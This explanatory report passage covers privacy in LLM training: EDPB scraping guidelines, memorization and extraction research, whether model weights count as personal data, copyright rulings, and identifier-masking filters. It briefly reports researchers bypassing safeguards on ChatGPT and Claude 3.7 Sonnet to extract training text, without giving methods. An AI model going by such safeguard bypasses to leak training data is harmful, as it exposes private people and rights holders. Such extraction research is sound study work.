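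Staab and colleagues offer a framework for checking what each technique protects. They ask whether the technique reduces what an adversary learns at each of six possible points of access, from the original collection to the finished model.

Filtering data after collection can also be used in pretraining, because it does not depend on a particular task. Developers already filter out duplicates and low-quality pages. They have to collect everything first, so filtering gives no protection against an untrustworthy collector. It protects the stored data only if they replace the raw copies with the cleaned version.

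The survey defines necessary data as the smallest set of records or details that reaches acceptable performance on a given task. This definition applies less well to a general-purpose model, because someone has to supply both the task and the acceptable level of performance. Research that explicitly addresses minimization has also dealt almost entirely with tables and recommendation data, where a column marked "date of birth" is easy to find and drop.

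### What the EDPB's draft guidelines require

The most detailed official answer so far is the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The board adopted them as a draft on 7 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October, and the law firm Reed Smith did not expect a final version before the end of the year. The guidelines cover private organizations that train generative models on scraped data, including data that someone else scraped. They do not cover data a company already holds, so they do not settle how it may use its own users' conversations.

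The EDPB reads data minimization as allowing training on very large datasets but forbidding the processing of personal data that the model does not need. The developer has to assess that need before scraping begins. This requirement conflicts with the industry argument that developers can only discover which data matters as they go along.

Before collection, a developer should consider synthetic data, set precise criteria and inventory the data involved. It should also filter out categories it doesn't need, such as bank transactions and locations, if it can separate them. Several of the EDPB's steps are fairly easy to imagine applying to a web corpus, but each is incomplete.

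| Step | Example in a web corpus | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out certain kinds of site | Skipping social networks used mainly by minors | Ordinary sites also contain private details |
| Respect sites that refuse scraping | Obeying robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what not to copy | The site's choice may not be the author's |
| Filter by format | Removing phone and social security numbers | Names and life stories have no fixed format |
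| Substitute synthetic data | Training on invented conversations | The model that invents them had to learn from real text |
| Anonymize or pseudonymize | Replacing a name with a placeholder | Other details may still identify the person |

The EDPB admits that limiting personal data while scraping on this scale is "a major challenge". It also accepts that developers may struggle to determine exactly whose data they hold, which makes compliance hard to demonstrate, but they must still demonstrate it. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on data protection, writes in *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* that readers might be surprised by the level of detail the board expects developers to address. He thinks major changes to the draft are unlikely.

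### How strict is the necessity test?

A developer also needs a legal ground for processing personal data. Asking everyone on the web for consent is impractical, so private developers usually rely on legitimate interest. Under the EDPB's three-part test, the developer must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary to pursue it, and people's interests and rights must not outweigh it.

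Most developers should pass the first part. The interest has to be lawful, clearly stated and real, and the EDPB gives developing a conversational agent as a possible example. If a general-purpose model's exact uses are still undecided, the EDPB recommends that developers describe the project's objective, including whether it is commercial or scientific.

Opinion 28/2024 says that to assess necessity, an authority should ask whether the processing serves the purpose and whether a less intrusive way exists. If the developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary. Otherwise, the authority should pay particular attention to how much personal data is processed and whether that amount is proportionate. Technical safeguards that make people harder to identify can help a developer meet this test. The draft guidelines add that narrowing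 the collection criteria, instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, "may be crucial".

Necessity depends heavily on how well a less intrusive alternative must work. The EDPB writes in the opinion that the alternative should achieve the purpose "just as effectively". In a footnote, however, it quotes a stricter test of necessity from a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign residents. Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who was advising the EU's Court of Justice, wrote that an alternative need not be the most effective, and that "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately".

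Whether an alternative must be "just as" effective or only adequate could decide the outcome for a frontier model. Removing 5% of a very large corpus at random hardly changes the model's predictions, but a developer could still insist that the smaller corpus is not "just as" effective, and it could say the same about almost any cut. If an adequate alternative is enough, the developer would have to accept small losses and explain why it could not accept larger ones. The draft guidelines say "equally effective", which favors developers, although an authority could reasonably treat a difference this small as no difference.

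### The balancing test and its two examples

A developer that passes the necessity test must still weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses. The EDPB considers how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns, what could happen to them and what they could reasonably expect. The harms it lists include a chilling effect, in which people censor themselves online because they know companies are collecting what they write.

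The test for expectations comes close to contextual integrity because it depends on where people published something and on what terms. The EDPB thinks users can reasonably expect companies to train on their posts if an open platform tells them that others may scrape those posts, but not if the platform forbids scraping and blocks crawlers. The platform's policy therefore largely determines what its users can expect, though many of them may never have read it. Nissenbaum would still ask whether the policy serves the purposes for which people came to the platform.

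If the balancing test goes against the developer, the developer can try to change the outcome by adding extra safeguards. It might exclude pages behind a login, publish a list of the sites it scraped, or let people object before collection begins. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as extra.

In the EDPB's example 6, an organization collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no additional measures to protect the data or prevent misuse. The organization cannot rely on legitimate interest.

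In example 7, the developer of a text model uses only freely accessible sources "where the data subjects have manifestly made the content public". The developer also respects copyright objections, limits memorization and harmful outputs, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. With these measures in place, the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

Example 7 is less reassuring for frontier developers than it first appears, because people often appear on pages they did not write. Newspapers report on mayors, job applicants post résumés that list their referees' phone numbers, and people write about their relatives. A crawler generally cannot tell whether the person described on a page put the information there. To match the example, a developer would have to exclude much of the web, including a lot of journalism. A developer that kept those pages would fall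 somewhere between the two examples and would have to argue its own case.

### Special category data collected by accident

The GDPR prohibits processing special category data, such as information about health or political opinions, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not on that list. A developer that scrapes the web will almost certainly collect some of this data and may be unable to recognize it until afterwards.

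The EDPB looks for a solution in *GC and Others*, a 2019 Court of Justice case about search engines. The court held that the prohibition applies to search engines too, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator had to check a link when the person concerned asked it to.

A model developer may be able to use the same reasoning if its processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways and it collects special category data only incidentally. It must also be difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether such data is present, and the developer must take measures within its power to keep the data from spreading.

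Those measures continue through the life of the model. The developer has to filter data before collecting it, delete what it finds afterwards, and delete data when someone makes a plausible request. During development, it must test whether outsiders can extract such data, and it must add output filters that block certain text from reaching users. After release, it has to monitor what the model produces. Hengesbaugh expects controls on sensitive data and on memorization to be among the hardest parts of the guidelines for companies to carry out.

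The comparison with search engines is debatable. A search engine can remove a link without changing the original page. The EDPB notes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. An output filter is the nearest equivalent to removing a link, but the information may remain in the model's weights.

A developer could plausibly meet the condition that collection was incidental for a stray mention of an illness on a gardening blog. It could hardly do so for the multiple sclerosis forum, where nearly every page concerns someone's health and the site's name makes that obvious. Unless another exception applies, the developer would have to leave the forum out. The model would then be trained without the patients' own descriptions of fatigue that were the reason for wanting the forum, and none of the four conditions accounts for that loss.

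## How much personal data do models memorize, and are the weights themselves personal data?

A developer may persuade a regulator that it needed a page for training and still face a problem if the model can repeat that page years later. The developer can delete its raw and cleaned copies of the forum post about multiple sclerosis, as storage limitation requires, but deleting them does not remove any copy in the weights. Researchers have measured how much models memorize, mostly with books and much less often with text about private people. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether the weights are themselves personal data, and part of that dispute depends on these measurements.

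### How researchers test for memorization

Memorization is the retention of specific training text in a model's weights. Researchers usually detect it through extraction, which means recovering the text from the model's outputs. In the standard test, they take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. The model picks the most probable token at every step, so its output is the same every time, and each passage counts as either extracted or not.

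Assistants normally choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore proposed measuring how likely a model is to produce the passage. If the probability in a single try is p, the probability that the passage appears at least once in n independent tries is

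1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a model produces a passage once in 1,000 tries on average. The probability that the passage appears at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 0.63, in 1,000 samples and 0.95 in 3,000 samples. The standard test would still count the passage as not memorized, because the model's most probable continuation is something else.

In one of the team's examples, Pythia 12B matched the training text for 36 tokens and then ranked the correct next token second. The standard test took the top-ranked token instead, and the output never returned to the original text. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage. Researchers can calculate this figure without generating thousands of answers, by running the passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

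A one-in-1,000 chance of generating a 50-token passage requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which models rarely sustain on unfamiliar text. Meeting the same threshold is much weaker evidence of memorization when the text is a short personal detail. A model with no training data about someone could guess the last three digits of her phone number once in every 1,000 tries.

Tests for exact matches also miss passages that a model reproduces with small changes. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) also counted continuations that differed from the original by a few tokens. For the model OLMo 2 32B and text from Wikipedia, this raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages had no chance of appearing word for word but a chance of over 85% of appearing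 in nearly identical form. How much a near copy matters for privacy depends on the information, since a passage with a changed preposition can still reveal someone's diagnosis, but a phone number with one wrong digit doesn't reveal that person's number.

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data, regardless of whether the model can reproduce it. These tests usually rely on the model predicting text from its training data slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on.

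In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered about 600 training passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some of which contained people's names and contact details. In 2022, Carlini and other colleagues found that memorization increases with model size, the number of times a text is repeated in the training data, and the length of the prompt. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got around ChatGPT's safeguards and recovered more than 10,000 training passages for about $200. Training the model to act as an assistant had hidden the memorized text but had not removed it.

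### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, looked for the upper limit. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random strings of tokens. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorizing them. As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the amount a model retained rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (One bit is enough to record the answer to a yes-or-no question.)

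At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its memorization capacity is about 0.002 bits per token. Morris and colleagues estimate that this corpus is about 7 terabytes, roughly 2,000 times what the model could memorize. It would be several times larger if stored as plain text. Such a model can contain only a tiny fraction of its training data word for word.

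The estimate of 3.6 gigabytes is uncertain because the 8-billion-parameter model is 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiment with random strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment on another family of models. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity would be about 0.8 gigabytes.

Even the lower figure is enough to store a lot of personal data. Ten random digits take about 33 bits, so 28.8 billion bits could hold about 870 million phone numbers if the model memorized nothing else. Real models use their capacity for many other things, but a limit on total memorization does not prevent a model from memorizing any particular person's number.

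To find out which texts a model has memorized, Morris and colleagues compared it with a reference model that had learned the language from more data. Roughly, the number of memorized bits is

log₂(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model)

or zero if the reference model predicts the text better. Suppose the reference model gives a certain phone number a probability of one in a billion, and the trained model gives it a probability of one half. The trained model has then memorized about 29 bits. If both models predict a sentence equally well, the trained model may simply know how people write.

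Once a corpus exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to replace details of individual texts with general patterns. When the corpus was large enough and had no duplicates, the models completed passages from it about as often as passages they had not been trained on.

But some texts were memorized far more than others, and the most memorized ones tended to contain rare words. In a model of 20 million parameters trained mostly on English, 17 of the 20 most memorized texts contained passages in other languages. The model could reproduce one Japanese text when given only its first token. The researchers had already removed duplicates, so repetition does not explain why some texts were memorized more. A person with an unusual name, or one who writes in a language that is rare in the corpus, might therefore be more exposed than most, though Morris and colleagues did not test this.

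### Whole books in the weights

Famous books show how misleading an average can be. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They moved a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability that a model given the first half of the window would produce the second half. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

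In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the whole book collection met the threshold. Yet the model had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and almost all of the first Harry Potter book. For passages covering 43% of *Harry Potter*, the model had at least a 50% chance of giving the exact continuation. The team also got a nearly perfect copy of the whole book by giving the model only its first few words. By contrast, extractable passages covered only 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, even with a threshold of 1%.

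The researchers also ran the test on books published after the models were trained to check that they were not counting lucky guesses. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places, no passage came close to the threshold.

Companies that sell access to a model usually add safeguards, such as output filters and training the model to refuse certain requests. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, all since replaced by newer ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter* nearly word for word without the team bypassing any safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the team bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% before refusing to continue.

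These percentages cannot be used to rank the models because the team used different settings for each. GPT-4.1's low figure also does not show that its weights contain less of the book, since the refusal ended the test. The team tried eleven books still under copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

### What about private people?

The results for books do not apply directly to private people's data, which is much rarer. Many websites quote or copy *Harry Potter*, but a forum post may exist on a single page. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained with invented biographies and other texts added to the corpus, so that researchers know exactly what each model was given. The results indicate that the risk of memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, so a single post among trillions of tokens is unlikely to be memorized.

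The tests on books also give the model a long, exact excerpt to continue. A recruiter who knows only an applicant's name cannot prompt the model this way, because that requires text such as the first 50 tokens of her post.

But a single sentence can harm a private person, and personal details are sometimes repeated more often than people realize. If the patient forum adds a signature with the woman's name and diagnosis to each of her posts, a crawler could collect that line hundreds of times. Developers can remove many such repetitions before training, but they sometimes miss those on pages that otherwise differ.

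Subramani and colleagues tested whether Pythia models had memorized real identifiers in the Pile. They gave the models up to 80 tokens of text that preceded an email address, phone number or IP address, and checked whether the models reproduced the identifier exactly. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of 483 hand-checked examples. It reproduced about 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses, but fewer than 5% of the phone numbers. Even a model with 160 million parameters completed 2.7%.

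Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that tests of this kind count correct guesses as memorization. If a prompt mentions Jane Smith and her employer's website, a model can infer her likely email address even if that address was not in its training data. The researchers tested three models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages and measured how much of each identifier was already in the prompt.

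Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. On average, the prompts for the correctly completed email addresses already contained about 90% of the address, compared with 50% for the others. Many of the phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the team excluded prompts with strong clues, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. With strong clues, the models could also complete addresses not in their training data.

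The team also asked the models for lists of email addresses and phone numbers without specifying a person. The few real ones the models produced included generic addresses that began with "info" or "service".

This is a good reason to distrust the 20% figure for email addresses. It is a weaker objection to the figures for phone numbers and IP addresses, because a model can't work those out from a person's name, though it can sometimes guess them from similar numbers nearby. But Luo and colleagues go too far in concluding that the practical risk is limited. Their models are small by current standards, and their main tests count only the model's most probable answer, so they miss some memorized text. They also did not study fine-tuning, where a developer may use people's conversations. And a correct guess can still expose someone, though what models infer is a separate question from what they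 memorize.

*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports leaks of personal information in tests of Meta's Llama 3.2 on 28 public figures, including actors, judges and politicians. Such people appear on many pages, so the results are weak evidence about someone who appears on only one.

A frontier model probably cannot reproduce the woman's forum post if it appeared only once in the training data, but nobody can infer that with confidence from an average. A developer could check by running her post through the model and calculating the probability the model assigns to it, as researchers do with books.

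### Can she find out whether the model used her post?

Membership inference tries to determine, without the developer's help, whether a text was in a model's training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested it under favorable conditions in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on different selections from the same web text, so they could compare how well models predicted a text with and without it in their training data.

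They measured success by the probability that the method scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect method 1. For models trained once on the amount of text that the scaling law recommends, the results ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Repetition made detection easier, and when the team trained one small model twice on half the data, its result rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

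Frontier developers train on far more text per parameter, which should make the average text harder to detect. Morris and colleagues predict that the simplest form of membership inference will do no better than chance for the average text once a model has about 100 training tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

The woman therefore cannot reliably tell from the model whether her post was in the corpus and would have to ask the developer, which may have kept records. A failed membership test is also not evidence that the post cannot be extracted. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easy a text was to detect and how easy it was to extract.

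### Hamburg's answer and the EDPB's

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that tokens and weights are fragments that do not identify anyone, and that a model can sometimes produce personal data without storing any. It also thought that extracting training data would generally take disproportionate effort.

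The Hamburg authority held that the GDPR still applies to personal data used in training and to what people type into a chatbot and receive from it. But it also held that people could not request access to the weights or erasure of data from them, and that a company could lawfully use a model even if the model's developer had broken the law during training.

The argument about fragments is weak, because a compressed photograph also consists of numbers that mean nothing individually, and software can still turn them back into a face. The authority's argument about effort is better, and its strength depends on the evidence. It is hard to maintain for famous books, since two commercial models reproduced most of one without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Luo and colleagues' results offer it some support for private people.

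The Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common position in September 2024, noting that national authorities disagreed. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, the EDPB said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities have to assess each one individually. It wrote that training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that information can relate to a person even if software is needed to decode it.

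The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or by accident. The EDPB includes probabilistic extraction, so a developer cannot rely only on a test that checks a single answer.

Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. Llama 3.1 70B memorized only 0.6% of the sampled book passages, but such a low rate would not help a developer if one of the memorized passages were somebody's medical history.

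The assessment covers all the means the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model. An authority should consider the cost and time required, the available technology, what other information people could obtain, and who has access to the model. A company may need to do less testing for a model that only its employees can use than for one that anyone can download. Output filters can make it harder to obtain personal data through queries but do not protect against someone who has the weights.

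The developer has to produce the evidence that a model is anonymous. The EDPB suggests that authorities look at how the developer selected and filtered its sources, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how the model performed in tests of extraction, membership inference and other attacks. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks that were tried. The EDPB also suggests documenting the ratio of training data to parameters. Morris and colleagues' capacity estimate helps explain why this is useful, but the ratio describes the whole corpus, not any one person's data. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

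The main weakness of the EDPB's test is that it does not give a number for "insignificant". A one-in-1,000 chance of extraction might be acceptable for a dull sentence that requires a 50-token prompt, but unacceptable for a diagnosis that appears when someone types a name. Developers also rarely know everyone who appears in their training data, so they cannot test the model for each person.

General-purpose assistants may fail an earlier test for anonymity. The EDPB says that a model cannot be anonymous if it is designed to supply personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person, or if it is fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice. An assistant that can answer questions about living politicians without searching the web arguably fits the first description, although a developer could reply that this ability is a side effect of general training. Even if a model contains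 personal data about a president, it may not contain any about the woman on the forum, and her rights depend on what it contains about her.

### What two copyright courts decided

Two courts considered a similar question about copyright in November 2025 and reached opposite results. In Munich, GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models did not store particular texts and that users were responsible for the outputs. But the Munich Regional Court held that the memorized lyrics were copies within the models, even though they took the form of probability values, and that the outputs were further copies for which OpenAI was responsible. It also held that the exception for text and data mining did not cover memorization. Ahmed and colleagues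 noted in January 2026 that the decision was under appeal.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about the model's outputs. It had also dropped its claims about training, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. One remaining question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible could be such a copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because it did not store or reproduce Getty's works. In December 2025, the court gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

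The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts considered different facts. The Munich case involved specific lyrics that the models could reproduce, while the London case did not involve specific images that users could extract. Neither ruling supports a general rule about whether models contain their training data.

Neither court was applying data protection law, which protects different things from copyright law. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but generally not the facts. If a model retains the fact that a named woman has multiple sclerosis but none of the wording of her post, it has probably not copied the post for copyright purposes, but it has still retained health data about her. The London ruling therefore does little to help a developer show that its model is anonymous. The Munich ruling is a better precedent for the woman's side, because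 the court rejected the idea that text stops being a copy once it has become a set of probabilities.

### Personal data for whom?

The EU's Court of Justice complicated the question further in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by the collapse of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

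The court held that coded data may be personal data for an organization that can identify the people concerned, but anonymous for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments, and it could. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which use the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

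A company that buys a model could try to rely on this reasoning, because the developer has the training corpus and can check what the model has memorized, while the buyer has only the weights. The argument might work for a memorized record that says "patient 4071" if only the developer can find out who that is, but not for a record that includes a full name and diagnosis, because anyone who obtains the text can identify the patient. The buyer would then have to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to extract the text, which depends on the measurements of extraction.

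### What depends on the answer

The woman's rights over the model, and the obligations of anyone who acquires it, depend on whether the weights are personal data. Her rights over the stored copies of her post are the same either way.

| | The weights contain her personal data | The weights are anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer must include the model in its answer to her request | The answer covers stored training data and chat logs, but not the weights |
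| Erasure | The developer may have to act on the model as well as the stored copies | The developer can delete the copies and leave the model unchanged |
| Passing the model on | The new controller must check how the developer obtained the data | The GDPR does not apply to the weights themselves |

Access is difficult in practice because nobody can search the weights by name. The GDPR relieves a controller of most of these duties if it can show that it cannot identify the person, unless she provides information that makes identification possible. She could supply her name and the text of her post, and the developer could test the model with both. A negative result would be more informative than a general statement that the model does not store data, though it would not prove that the model retained nothing.

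Erasure could be much more expensive. If her data is in the weights and she has a right to have it erased, deleting the post from the corpus protects her only in future models. For the existing model, the developer has to retrain it, try to remove the information, or argue that blocking it from the outputs is enough. Each option has limits.

The EDPB distinguishes between selling a model that still contains personal data and selling one that has become anonymous. A company that deploys another developer's model should, if the model contains personal data, assess whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. It should check the sources and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and investigate more thoroughly when its own use of the model poses greater risks. A hospital, for example, would have more to check than a company that uses the model to sort invoices.

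The EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect a model's later use if the developer can show that the finished model is anonymous. This position gives developers a reason to prevent memorization. It could also let a company benefit from data it had no right to collect, although authorities can still penalize the collection itself. In the Hamburg authority's view, no language model contains personal data, so buyers would not need to investigate.

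The question matters most for models with downloadable weights. A company that runs its own model can change it or add a filter when someone complains. Once the company publishes the weights, it cannot alter or recall the copies other people have, and those people can run the model without any filter.

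## What can be filtered out or protected before and during training?

A developer has much more control over personal data before and during training than afterwards. It can leave out a website, delete repeated text, replace names with placeholders, or train the model so that no single passage has much influence on the weights. All of these measures let some personal data through, and the last, which offers the strongest guarantee, reduces the model's capability the most.

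### Choosing what to copy

The simplest protection is not to copy a page. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which three provincial regulators joined, OpenAI does not get around paywalls or login pages. It also leaves out sites that mainly offer personal data, such as genealogy sites and contact directories, along with pirated material, adult content, hate speech and spam. But it told the regulators that it did not screen out social networks or sites aimed at children, and they concluded that the training data probably included discussion forums too. OpenAI's reason is that a model needs casual, unedited exchanges to learn how people talk to each other.

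A website's operator can also opt out by using the site's robots.txt file to tell GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, not to crawl it. This doesn't affect copies others have already made. OpenAI also takes text from Common Crawl, which has its own crawler and an archive of more than 250 billion pages going back to 2008. Only the operator can opt out, so the woman who wrote about her multiple sclerosis can't do so for her own post. She can ask OpenAI to filter her details out of future training runs, but the company will do so only if it can verify that the details are hers, which is difficult for anyone with a common name.

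The scaling law suggests that removing a random part of a very large corpus has little effect on a model's performance, but developers don't exclude text at random. A developer that drops every patient forum removes very little text, but that text includes most of what patients have written about living with their illnesses.

### Deleting repeated text

After collection, developers usually delete duplicates. Software computes a short fingerprint of each passage and keeps only one copy of those that match. To find near copies, it checks how many short runs of words two pages share. Models memorize repeated text much more readily, so deduplication reduces memorization without anyone deciding what is private. It reduces capability only slightly, because a model learns much less from a second copy of a page than from the first.

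A deduplication program that compares whole pages would miss a signature repeated under all of the woman's forum posts. One that looks for repeated lines would catch it, but would miss a fact that people keep rewording. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked records of shell companies that more than 300 journalists discussed in secret for over a year. Deduplicating the journalists' emails would not necessarily make a model less likely to learn the secret, because the messages discussed the same matter in different words.

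Developers also often put some repetition back by including their best sources several times to give them more weight. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report on a small Google model of the same name, the training mixture could contain a single document up to seven times, though the number was below three for most sources.

### Finding and masking identifiers

The oldest way to mask identifiers is to search for patterns, such as an @ sign in the middle of a string or ten digits in a row. This is fast and works well for email addresses, but it cannot find names, which have no fixed form. It also mistakes other numbers for phone numbers, as Subramani and colleagues found in the Pile. Newer tools use a small language model to classify each word based on the text around it.

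OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it now runs such a tool on web text, licensed text and users' conversations before training. The tool masks private individuals' names and social media handles, and personal phone numbers, email addresses and home addresses. OpenAI says the tool can distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters, and would mask a politician's home address but keep the office address. Opinions and descriptions of people stay in the text, but the tool is supposed to remove the identifiers that connect them to someone.

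OpenAI did not let the regulators examine its systems, so this account rests on the company's own description and tests. Masking limits what a model can learn, but OpenAI also keeps the unmasked data, which an intruder could steal.

In April 2026 OpenAI published Privacy Filter, a masking model that anyone can download and run on a laptop. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally, although the announcement does not identify this version as the tool in the Canadian report. Privacy Filter gives each token a probability of belonging to each of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole passage, so that it masks "12 3rd St." as one address rather than three fragments.

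In the model's documentation, OpenAI (2026) reports that the model found 98% of the tokens that belonged to personal data (its recall) in a standard benchmark of invented text. Of the tokens it flagged, 94% were correct, or 97% after OpenAI fixed errors in the benchmark's labels. OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators similar figures for its internal tool, with a recall of 98–99% and a false positive rate of 3–6%.

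Suppose a training corpus contains 10 billion identifiers, counting names. A filter that catches 98% of them leaves

10 billion × 0.02 = 200 million

in the text. If 94% of what it masks is really personal, it also masks about 630 million harmless items, such as the names of public figures that the model was meant to learn.

Recall falls on less familiar text. On a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, Privacy Filter's recall was 79.5%, which would leave about 2 billion of the 10 billion identifiers undetected. Unusual account numbers explain part of the drop, and fine-tuning on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised recall to 96%. But a web corpus covers a huge number of subjects, and nobody has labeled examples for all of them.

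The model also depends heavily on clues in the surrounding text. OpenAI tested it on simple English sentences in which a phrase like "my home landline number" came before the identifier, came after it, or was absent.

| Recall by type of identifier | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | 100.0% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
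| Password or other secret | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

The low figures for addresses are surprising because an address is among the most dangerous things to leave beside a name. Recall also varies by language. In a similar test with the clue before the identifier, it was 96% in English but only about 72% in Turkish, Arabic and Indonesian.

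OpenAI warns that the filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so the 2% of identifiers that get through are not a random sample. In tests by Morris and colleagues, rare words and scarce languages also made memorization more likely. A model may therefore be most likely to memorize data about the people a filter is most likely to miss.

### Why masked text can still identify someone

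Suppose the filter masks the woman's name, but her post still mentions that she teaches at a school in a certain city and has twins. If 100,000 people in her country have multiple sclerosis, one in 50 of them teaches, one in 200 lives in that city and one in 50 has twins, the expected number of people who fit is

100,000 × 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 0.2

These proportions are invented, and the calculation assumes that the traits are unrelated. But with an expected number that low, the person who wrote the post is probably the only one who fits, and a colleague would need far fewer details to recognize her.

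It is also hard to tell where private information in ordinary prose begins and ends. In an example from Brown and colleagues, Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced. Deleting her message does not remove the information if Bob's reply asks about custody of the children, or if he tells Charlie. To catch every mention, a filter would have to recognize that a question about custody implies a divorce, and that the divorce is Alice's. Brown and colleagues conclude that masking is useful for items with a fixed form, such as phone numbers, but does not justify claiming that a dataset preserves privacy. OpenAI likewise warns that its filter is not an anonymization tool.

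Masking would still give the woman on the forum substantial protection. The recruiter in the earlier example asked about her by name, and a model trained on text that never included her name next to her illness would have no basis for connecting the two. That protection depends on the filter catching her name everywhere it appears with the diagnosis.

### Replacing real text with invented text

When a filter finds a real name or number, a developer can replace it with a made-up one instead of a placeholder. The sentence still reads naturally, and a reader cannot easily tell a real name that the filter missed from the invented ones. But a made-up name may belong to an actual person, and the model could then associate that person with someone else's illness.

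Developers can also replace whole documents with synthetic ones, for instance by having a model write new patient stories that resemble real ones. But that model has to learn from real stories, and if it memorizes a passage, it can copy it into the synthetic text. The invented stories may also lack the odd, specific details that made the real ones useful. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it was expanding its use of synthetic data, but that no less intrusive method could yet produce a highly capable model.

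### Skipping some of the tokens

Hans, Wen and colleagues proposed a way to avoid training on every token of a passage in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024). Their Goldfish loss leaves out a fraction of the tokens:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ log p(token | the text before it), summed only over the tokens in G

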